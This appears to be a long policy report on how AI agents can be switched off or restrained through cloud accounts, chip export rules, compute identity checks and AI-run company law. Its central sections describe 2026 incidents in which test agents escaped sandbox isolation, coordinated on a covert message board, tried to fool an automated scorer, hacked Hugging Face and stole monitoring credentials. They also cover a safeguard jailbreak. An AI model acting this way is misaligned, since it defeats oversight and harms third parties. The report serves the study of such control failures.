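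| Layer | Who holds it | How concentrated | How fast they can withdraw it | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's account | The developer, or a cloud firm reselling the model | Three developers had nearly 90% of business spending in 2025 | Minutes | That operator's agents, at their next step |
| Developer's interface | The developer | One or a few holders for each hosted model | Minutes to hours | Every agent using the model |
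| Cloud servers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller firms | The top three had just over 60% in late 2025 | Minutes, unless the contract requires notice | Everything on those servers |
| Data centre | A cloud firm, a developer or a landlord | Hundreds of large sites | Hours | Everything at that site |
| Power and network | Electricity company and network carriers | Often one electricity company per site | Minutes to days, depending on backups | Everything at that site |
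| Chips | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and others | Nvidia has 39% of leading developers' future agreements | Sales can stop in days, but the effect takes years | Growth and replacement |
| Chip factories and their machines | TSMC, Samsung and Intel; ASML | TSMC had about 70% of contract revenue in 2025 | Years | Growth and replacement |

### Fast and slow controls

Egan and Heim base much of their argument on the fact that a cloud provider can restrict a customer's access at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 chips, an export ban stops it from buying more, and a tenth of its remaining chips fail each year. After five years it would still have about 59,000. A rival that started with the same number and doubled its stock every year would have 3.2 million. The ban would leave the developer far behind, but it wouldn't switch off any of the developer's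 agents on the day it took effect.

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese companies renting American computing power because a company that rents stays within reach of an American order, while one that can't rent has more reason to develop its own supply. This argument is weaker for customers who rent chips to train a model, since they can usually take the weights with them afterwards. Closing the account then prevents the next training run, but the customer keeps the existing model. A provider therefore has much more power over an agent that has to stay on its servers than over a company that needs them for three months of training.

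### Parler, Nayara and the Criminal Court

Cloud and software companies have already closed the accounts of whole organisations. On 9 January 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, Amazon told Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, that it would suspend Parler's account the following night. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence and that Parler could not moderate its users effectively. Apple and Google also removed Parler's app from their app stores.

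Parler went offline and sued Amazon. On 21 January a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the account, and Parler came back on 15 February with a smaller host, SkySilk. Amazon's decision took down a large website in about a day and kept it down for five weeks. Parler could return because it still had its data and needed only one company willing to host it.

Microsoft's suspension of Nayara Energy in July 2025 was shorter and did less damage. Nayara is an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns 49 per cent. The European Union sanctioned it on 18 July, and four days later Microsoft cut off its staff email and Teams accounts. Nayara complained that it had paid for the service and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the accounts within days. Nayara had meanwhile moved its email to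 an Indian provider, Rediff, and its refinery kept running. Microsoft's services were a weak chokepoint because a refinery depends far more on crude oil and tankers than on Teams, but the suspension did allow European sanctions to disrupt an office in Mumbai.

The case of the International Criminal Court (ICC) is less clear. The United States sanctioned its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025 over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had switched to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never "ceased or suspended" its services to the ICC. It acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official after discussions with the court, but did not say publicly who had carried it out. The report and Microsoft's statement can both be true, since Khan could lose his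 email while the court kept its services. That autumn the ICC said it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German alternative.

In all three cases, the provider knew exactly whose account to close. A provider looking for a dangerous AI agent may not.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider has its customers' billing details and basic technical data about how they use its hardware. Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider could probably use this data to tell large training runs from the large-scale running of finished models, and to estimate how much computing each involved. A customer who rents 1,000 chips for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, the total is about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The provider can calculate this total, which is a tenth of the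 threshold in Senator Sanders's bill, without reading the customer's files.

The provider would have to look at the customer's code and data to find out which model is running or what data went into it. Contracts usually forbid this, and some providers sell "confidential computing", which uses features of the chip to hide the code and data even from the provider. Heim and colleagues therefore judged in 2024 that providers could not yet cut off a particular model wherever it ran, though they rate closing an account as highly feasible and say that providers do it widely. If a government ordered every cloud company to stop a stolen model, the companies could close the accounts it named but would struggle to find any others running the model.

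Microsoft ran into this limit in 2025, after the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft relied on that reporting to know what to look for, and reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's content. In September it disabled some of the unit's cloud and AI services. The developer of a hosted model is better placed to notice misuse, because an agent's instructions and actions pass through the developer's servers in readable form.

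### Identity checks for computing power

Egan and Heim propose extending banks' know-your-customer (KYC) duty to companies that rent out large amounts of compute. The provider would record the customer's registered name, directors, beneficial owners and stated purpose, and check them against government registries. It would also monitor how the customer uses its chips, report high-risk customers to the government, and refuse service to any customer the government had barred.

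The full checks would apply only to customers using about as much compute as it took to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which cost an estimated $50 million. Customers who spend that much usually have to negotiate with a sales team, so the provider already knows something about them. For customers who buy gradually, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. They also want real penalties for providers, since American banks largely ignored their reporting duties until a federal court fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

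The paper is mostly about companies and foreign armies, but a footnote considers an AI agent that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire compute so that it can copy itself. The paper recommends that checks on new customers make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. This is a good reason to have the checks, but the $50 million threshold is far too high to catch such an agent, which would need much less compute than a company training a new model. The paper also suggests lighter checks for all cloud customers, which would be more useful here. Even those would catch only an agent that applied in its own name, not one that used a shell company or a paid helper to apply for it.

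The US government proposed something close to the lighter version in January 2024. The proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have made American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the duties extended to foreign resellers and carried out two presidential orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained highly capable models, and BIS could have restricted access for people who used the servers for attacks.

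The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected to the department that the rule had no coherent scope, gave too little guidance on what an adequate identity check would involve, and misjudged how much customer information providers could get. It asked the department to promote voluntary programmes against abuse first. The complaint about information has some merit, because a company that sells through resellers may never deal with the person using its servers. But banks faced a similar problem with accounts that one firm holds for another, and regulators responded by requiring more checks.

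The proposal seems to have gone no further. The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists no later step. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office in January 2025. US law therefore still places no general duty on cloud companies to identify their customers.

### Rules and bills in late 2026

American policy has instead concentrated on keeping computing power from China. From 2022 the United States banned sales of the best AI chips to Chinese companies, but it did not clearly stop them from renting the same chips elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that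 the Shanghai start-up INF Tech got the use of about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The contract was worth around $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found its Chinese customer.

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule to close this gap. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or countries under US arms embargoes. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the rule would cover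 INF Tech's deal but still allow smaller ones.

The rule also brings in identity checks indirectly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre won't provide this information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before it ships anything. Even a Malaysian operator that doesn't care about an American rule on cloud customers has a reason to cooperate, because it wants next year's chips. BIS therefore uses a slow control, withholding future chips, to make foreign companies do the customer checks that a fast one requires. Data centres that already supply a lot of computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence.

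The rule was due to take effect on publication, which BIS had scheduled for 19 November. It may not survive a court challenge in full. BIS used to advise that selling computing power was not an export, because the seller ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, which suggests BIS did not think it already had it.

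That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let BIS license remote use of controlled chips and punish violations. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, as ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the Senate acts. Even without the law, Nvidia reportedly won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

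The Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling, has better prospects. It passed a House committee by 42 votes to none in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, but has passed one every year for more than half a century.

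The March version of the bill gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips, so that officials can check whether someone has diverted them. The department could choose either location checks by computer signal or periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The objection is sound, but random visits would solve the problem. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) adds that the bill does not force manufacturers to build in location tracking or a remote off switch. Officials might therefore learn that a chip had reached the wrong country but be unable to switch it off remotely.

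### Ways round the cloud, and the risk of abuse

A customer who fails an identity check can try another provider. A customer can also divide a large project among several accounts, each below the threshold, much as people split bank deposits to avoid a reporting limit. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch this, though the providers would first need guidance on competition law. Egan and Heim also expected American companies' ownership reports to expose some shell companies, but FinCEN no longer requires those reports, so a cloud provider would have to identify the owners itself.

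Foreign providers are a bigger problem, because strict American checks could send customers abroad. Heim and colleagues think the scheme depends on other countries adopting it. The usual reply is that the United States has leverage because foreign data centres still want American chips, and the November rule is a test of how far that leverage goes. The leverage should work best on large operators that buy new chips every year. It will do little about a small host that already owns a few dozen chips, or one that buys from Chinese manufacturers.

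Some users don't need a provider because they own their hardware. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to companies that run large data centres for their own use, so that a developer could not escape them by calling the work internal. Large sites are hard to hide, and Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. But a room with a few servers looks like any other office, and an agent running there has no cloud account that a provider could close.

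Cloud providers see little of their customers' work, which matters most when nobody has noticed a harmful agent yet. If a developer discovers an agent attacking a hospital, it can give the provider the account number, and the provider can suspend the account without reading anyone's files. More monitoring would help find unnoticed agents, but it would also expose the confidential work of thousands of lawful customers. Heim and colleagues want to limit it to the few companies working at the largest scale.

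A provider could still cut off the wrong customer, or cut off the intended one for bad reasons. Nayara lost its email over sanctions that its own government did not recognise, and a government that can disconnect a dangerous AI agent could use the same power against a newspaper or a court. Britain protects bank customers by requiring 90 days' notice before an account is closed, which is far too long for an agent that can do serious damage in an afternoon. It would probably be better to let a provider suspend an account at once, but require it to restore the account within a few days unless a judge agrees to a longer suspension. British courts already do something similar when they appoint a provisional liquidator before the full hearing. An honest business could still lose several days of work to a mistaken suspension, and someone would have to decide who should compensate it.

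## What happened when hosted AI systems were restricted or halted in 2026?

In the two main cases of 2026, the developer could switch its model off within hours, but in one case the developer took far too long to realise that it should. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models, and by the next day Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer. In July agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and OpenAI took nine days to find out that its agents were responsible.

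### The order to Anthropic

The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered Mythos 5, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for the general public. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for the company. The company said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

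The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the warning about it came from Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, already known software flaws, and that rival models could find them too. If so, the order removed two products but left the same capability on sale elsewhere. But Anthropic had an interest in saying this, and the letter gave outsiders little to check the claim against.

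On 26 June a second letter let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. Engadget cites a *Financial Times* report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the ban on Fable because Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

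The Commerce Department used an unusual legal basis, an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence and doesn't require an industry-wide rule. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two powers behind the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

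Mayer Brown doubts that these powers were broad enough for the order. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country. In addition, Anthropic's customers use its models only remotely, and the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada was still asking a court to strike down the order when the department withdrew it.

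The department wrote to a registered company with assets and named executives, and the company's engineers carried out the restrictions, so officials did not have to find a server or a running copy of the model. Officials were also less hesitant than they had been with the largest banks, although Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable. They may have hesitated less partly because customers could still use Anthropic's older models.

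The order took effect quickly, but it cut off Americans as well as the foreigners it targeted, because Anthropic could not quickly tell the two groups apart. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have disconnected fewer Americans, but its customers would have given up some privacy.

The White House also asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of approved partners at first. OpenAI did so but objected to making this the long-term default. These restrictions limited who could use a finished model but did little about what a developer did with its models in its own tests, where the trouble started in July.

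### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its agents could hack, and had turned off some of the safeguards that its public models have. It ran the agents in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Most of the damage came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of its new model, played a smaller part.

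About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a test exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. Some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have been impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI testing organisation METR with Redwood Research, concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

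The table follows the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI repairs a service that the agents had compromised, then resumes testing |
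| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 23 July | OpenAI staff report that the research model and its relatives are shut down |
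| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

Other accounts give slightly different dates, mostly because they count from different events. Hugging Face's later reconstruction covers the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July, but the agents were inside its systems for only about two and a half of those days. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face under 16 July. OpenAI's later technical report dates it to 17 July.

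### Nine days to find the operator

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its staff closed the way in, cancelled the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. But they could not stop agents running on someone else's servers, and on 16 July they did not know whose servers those were or whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one. They reported the attack to the police, who would have needed to know which company to contact before they could order a shutdown.

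Safeguards on other hosted models also hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The commercial models it first tried refused to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. OpenAI had turned off safeguards of this kind for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI learned partly by luck that the agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert on their own network, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had used them, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own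 investigation.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the agents' activity on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack on its own servers. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

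OpenAI had also missed earlier chances to intervene. The on-call staff who investigated the 27 June alert knew that the agents were using a shared service as a message board and a route through the network, but advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI started stopping it 22 days later. The repair in early July accidentally erased the message board, but OpenAI then ran more agents in a similar environment, and they had a new board within about a day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the people leading the July repair did not know about the board or understand why it mattered, although another team had seen signs of it in May.

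### How well the shutdown worked

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37. That five-and-a-half-hour response was much faster than the five months the US Treasury took to sanction Grinex, but it gave the agents time to do more damage. Within three hours of the alert, they had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. At Hugging Face, they had gone from running code on one machine to controlling several groups of servers in under 13 hours. A company that takes a working day to respond to agents like these may be too late.

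Once OpenAI acted, it had a big advantage over Hugging Face, because the models ran on computers it controlled. It could block the whole test without working out which of the 1,200 agents were dangerous. The clean-up took longer. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 file stores that they had used for messages.

By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that every job using the research model and related models had stopped, but six days later they found another saved version still in light use. METR judged in a separate 2026 assessment that unauthorised agents inside AI companies would probably not survive an active investigation. OpenAI's discovery suggests that such an investigation needs to be thorough.

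It is not clear what ended the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI credits Hugging Face's staff with stopping it on Hugging Face's servers. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not establish why the runs ended. OpenAI did not deliberately shut the agents down until a week later, so the shutdown can't have ended the attack. It did stop the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network.

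Most of the evidence about the delay comes from OpenAI. METR's investigators worked at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand transcripts, relying heavily on AI agents to analyse them because the transcripts were so long. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's detection and response. OpenAI could also remove unpublished information from their report, although METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Still, the most damaging facts are probably reliable, because OpenAI had little reason to invent warnings it had missed.

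### The pauses in training

After pausing the research model, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had also suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

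Another pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had evaded internet restrictions during a training run on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents probing US government websites over the summer.

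The July shutdown of one model was unlikely to be enough, because part of the problem came from how OpenAI trained its models. Axios reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment when their proper tools did not work. Other models trained the same way could learn the same habit. The broader pause in September was therefore more sensible, but it was voluntary, and OpenAI would decide when its safeguards were good enough to end it.

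### A working switch, used late

OpenAI's defenders can fairly say that the off switch worked. The company began stopping its agents within six hours of the alert on 19 July, without a court order. Although the agents had gained administrator access to part of its network, they could not keep themselves running. A company that had sold the same agents to a thousand customers would have found it harder to stop them, but could still have closed the accounts.

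But OpenAI used the switch only after its agents had harmed another company, and only because it happened to notice them on its own network. We can infer little from its quick response on 19 July about how long a less noticeable group of agents could have continued. The people deciding whether to stop a test also work for the company that wants the results. Outsiders could not have decided for them, because until 20 July nobody outside OpenAI knew which company to call. The Commerce Department could act quickly in June because it knew the names of the models and their developer from the start.

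Some security specialists see mostly familiar mistakes. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the missed warnings and weak oversight. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lessons are old, such as isolating any system that runs untrusted code, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new. Neither uses the word negligence, but the harshest version of their argument is that OpenAI was negligent because it switched off safeguards on unusually persistent agents, learned that they were misusing its network and let them carry on.

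In OpenAI's defence, the agents used previously unknown software flaws, and its staff repaired the ones they found in early July. The decision of 27 June is much harder to excuse. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, which suggests the problem is not limited to one company, though all three may have been careless.

Courts may decide whether OpenAI was negligent. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. OpenAI can be investigated and sued like any other company, which gives it a reason to be more careful next time.

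OpenAI has promised clearer rules on which warnings must go to senior staff and who can stop a test. Those rules should make a repeat of the June decision less likely. AI developers could also agree to search their own records whenever a company reports an attack by unidentified agents. If OpenAI had searched its records on 16 July, it might have found the connection several days earlier, before its agents read the 956 secrets.

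## Can an AI agent hold a company or a bank account, and would that make it easier to control?

An AI agent can run a company and spend the money in its bank account, but it cannot legally own either. No AI is a legal person, so any contract an agent signs or money it earns belongs to a human or a company. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Alabama's attorney general could subpoena OpenAI but not the agents. Officials in Delaware and Argentina want to create companies managed by AI agents, and argue that these would be easier to hold responsible. Several American states have instead passed laws denying AI personhood.

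### Whose money and whose contract?

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every American state except New York has adopted, two programs can make a binding contract without a human reading it. The contract binds the people or companies that use the programs. If an agent orders 5,000 heaters instead of 500, the supplier normally has a claim against whoever used the agent.

Air Canada tried to avoid this kind of responsibility after its website's chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a bereavement discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument in February 2024 and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

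An AI agent may have the password or card for a bank account, but the account holder is the person or company whose identity the bank checked. Cryptocurrency comes closest to an exception because an agent can hold the private key itself, though the agent could not sue a thief who took the coins.

### Companies with no members

In 2014 Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a way to give software most of the powers of a legal person without changing the law. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), a common American type of company whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules in a private operating agreement.

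A founder would set up an LLC with herself as the only member and sign an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a program decides. She would then resign without naming a successor. The program would still not be a legal person, but the LLC would be one, with no human directing it.

Most LLC statutes dissolve a company that has had no members for a set time, often 90 days. Bayern argued that the model statute many states follow lets the founder waive this rule in the operating agreement. If a court disagreed, the founder could set up two LLCs that own each other, so that neither lacks a member. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC*, recall that Nay made a similar argument in *Science* in 2023, writing that nothing in the law of several states clearly prevents an AI agent from running a company with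 no human in charge. Nay now runs Norm Ai, which builds AI systems that apply laws and regulations, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's reading (Mind Matters, *Your Software Could Have More Rights Than You*, 2019) but took it as a warning. In a 2018 article he predicted that companies without human controllers would have their greatest advantage over companies run by people in crime and terrorism. A registered name would let the software trade without revealing that it was software, and governments often cannot tell who controls a company. He also doubted that any one government could stop this, because companies can move their registration and states compete for their fees.

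The experiments with formation agents support part of LoPucki's argument, because software could email the less careful ones as easily as the researchers did.

Critics of Bayern, such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer, think courts would refuse to read the statutes in a way their drafters never intended. Under Delaware's LLC statute, a company with no members dissolves unless someone takes the last member's place. Patibanda-Sanchez has said an AI agent probably could not start an LLC in Delaware because of various "human touches" in the state's policies, according to Government Technology.

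The critics are probably right about a company that openly has no members. But the operating agreement is private, so a court may not see it until someone sues. A founder can also get much the same result without a loophole by remaining the only member, signing whatever needs a signature and letting the program make every decision.

### Did Manfred form its own company?

In May 2026 ClawBank, a start-up that sells financial services for AI agents, said that its agent Manfred had formed an American company. Manfred had supposedly also obtained a tax number from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a federally insured bank account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian* traces the story to a CoinDesk report and attributes to ClawBank the claim that this was a first. In Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers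 and Opened a Crypto Wallet*, ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, qualifies that claim with "to the company's knowledge".

*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by the cryptocurrency infrastructure company BlockEden.xyz, says no human signed the founding documents. But *An AI Just Got a Bank Account*, a post on the personal blog Rentier Digital, says Conder signed as guarantor and would answer for the company if it broke a contract or injured someone. Neither post reproduces the documents.

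The version with a guarantor is easier to believe. The IRS requires a private company applying for a tax number to name a human "responsible party", and American banks must generally record a person who controls the company. If Manfred's papers named nobody, someone broke the rules. If they named Conder, he founded the company in a fairly ordinary way and used software to fill in the forms.

None of these reports names the bank or explains what it checked. JBizNews reports that Manfred registered the company in Ohio after claiming to have a bank account. If Manfred already had one, it must originally have been in someone else's name.

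Meow, a rival service, describes its product more plainly in *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026), which tells customers that an agent can form a company and open a bank account for them. ClawBank later announced that two agents had signed a contract over a logo, after Conder told them to find "another legal entity" and buy or sell something. Under current law, any such contract would be between the companies the agents acted for.

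Manfred's company can exist only if Ohio registers it, although Manfred posted that it did not itself "need permission to exist". An agent can now do most of the paperwork, which seems to be new and makes companies cheaper to set up. An authority that wants to stop such a company can still look for the human who signed the paperwork.

### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's proposal would give companies managed by AI agents a legal form of their own, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a subcommittee to work on it after the state legislature passed a resolution. The resulting draft is the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June 2026. Under the draft, an AIC could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. It could not go into banking, but it could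 have a bank account, because the draft counts deposits towards the cash an AIC must hold.

Each AIC would have exactly one member, which could be a human or an ordinary Delaware company but not another AIC. An AIC that lost its member would dissolve, so the draft rules out Bayern's memberless company. But during the trial only organisations could apply, so the member would be a company, and the public filing would not have to name that company's owners.

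The member would have to keep enough capital in the AIC for its assets to exceed its debts, including possible debts such as pending claims, by more than a minimum that the secretary of state sets. The AIC must also hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC has $500,000 in assets, including $150,000 in cash, and owes $300,000. It passes, because its assets exceed its debts by $200,000 and its cash exceeds the minimum. Then customers bring claims that will probably cost $250,000. The AIC's debts are now $550,000, so it needs more than $650,000 in assets. The member must add a little over $150,000, and a creditor can enforce that duty.

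Owning the AIC would not otherwise make the member liable for its debts. The member could lose this protection by using the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or by letting it do business outside its stated purpose. But the duty to top up the AIC's capital seems to conflict with this protection. Each new claim raises the amount of capital required, so a literal reading of the duty could make the member pay for most of the harm the agent causes. Judges or legislators would have to settle how far the duty goes.

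The agent would have to record every action in a signed log. The draft also presumes that the agent knows anything it could work out from its training and abilities, and that it intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does. Without these presumptions, an AIC accused of fraud could argue that software doesn't intend anything. The Innovation Attorney, a lawyer's newsletter, asks whether the log might become the evidence that strips the member of its protection. It could if, for instance, it showed that the member had read about illegal trades and let them continue, and that possibility would be a good reason to require the log.

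The trial would last 30 months, and each company could test its idea for up to 24. Applicants would have to swear that they could terminate the agent. The secretary of state could suspend a test and order the AIC to dissolve immediately if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Such an order would be about as fast as appointing a provisional liquidator in Britain, but no judge would have to approve it. The company could appeal only to a committee that the secretary chairs. A creditor or the attorney general could also ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to dissolve the AIC.

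State legislators are expected to consider the draft when they return in January 2027, according to WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*. Because the draft includes a tax, it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

### Delaware's critics

Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that the proposal had no overarching plan to deal with the harm AI-run companies might cause. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying to define where liability falls, not to shield anyone from it. But the draft's main author, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that companies would join the trial to test an autonomous business with a liability shield.

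State senator Stephanie Hansen said that reports of AI agents escaping their test environments made her hesitate. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, answered that those incidents involved technical sandboxes, whereas Delaware's sandbox is a supervised legal trial. The distinction is correct, but the legal trial depends partly on technical control. A company can truthfully swear that it can terminate its agent, yet take far too long to notice that it should, as OpenAI did in July.

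Delaware also has a financial interest in the proposal. Taxes and fees from companies bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit". The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the official who would run the programme announced it with the founder of Norm Ai, the firm building it. Her department declined to tell WHYY whether the state was paying Norm Ai. These concerns don't make the proposal a bad one, but they are a reason to have someone other than the secretary of state decide appeals.

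### Argentina's automated companies

In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace its 1972 companies law. According to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*, the present law requires a company to have members, who may be people or other companies that people represent. The bill would create automated companies, which need no employees for their ordinary business because algorithms or AI agents do it. Each would have to include "Automatizada" in its name.

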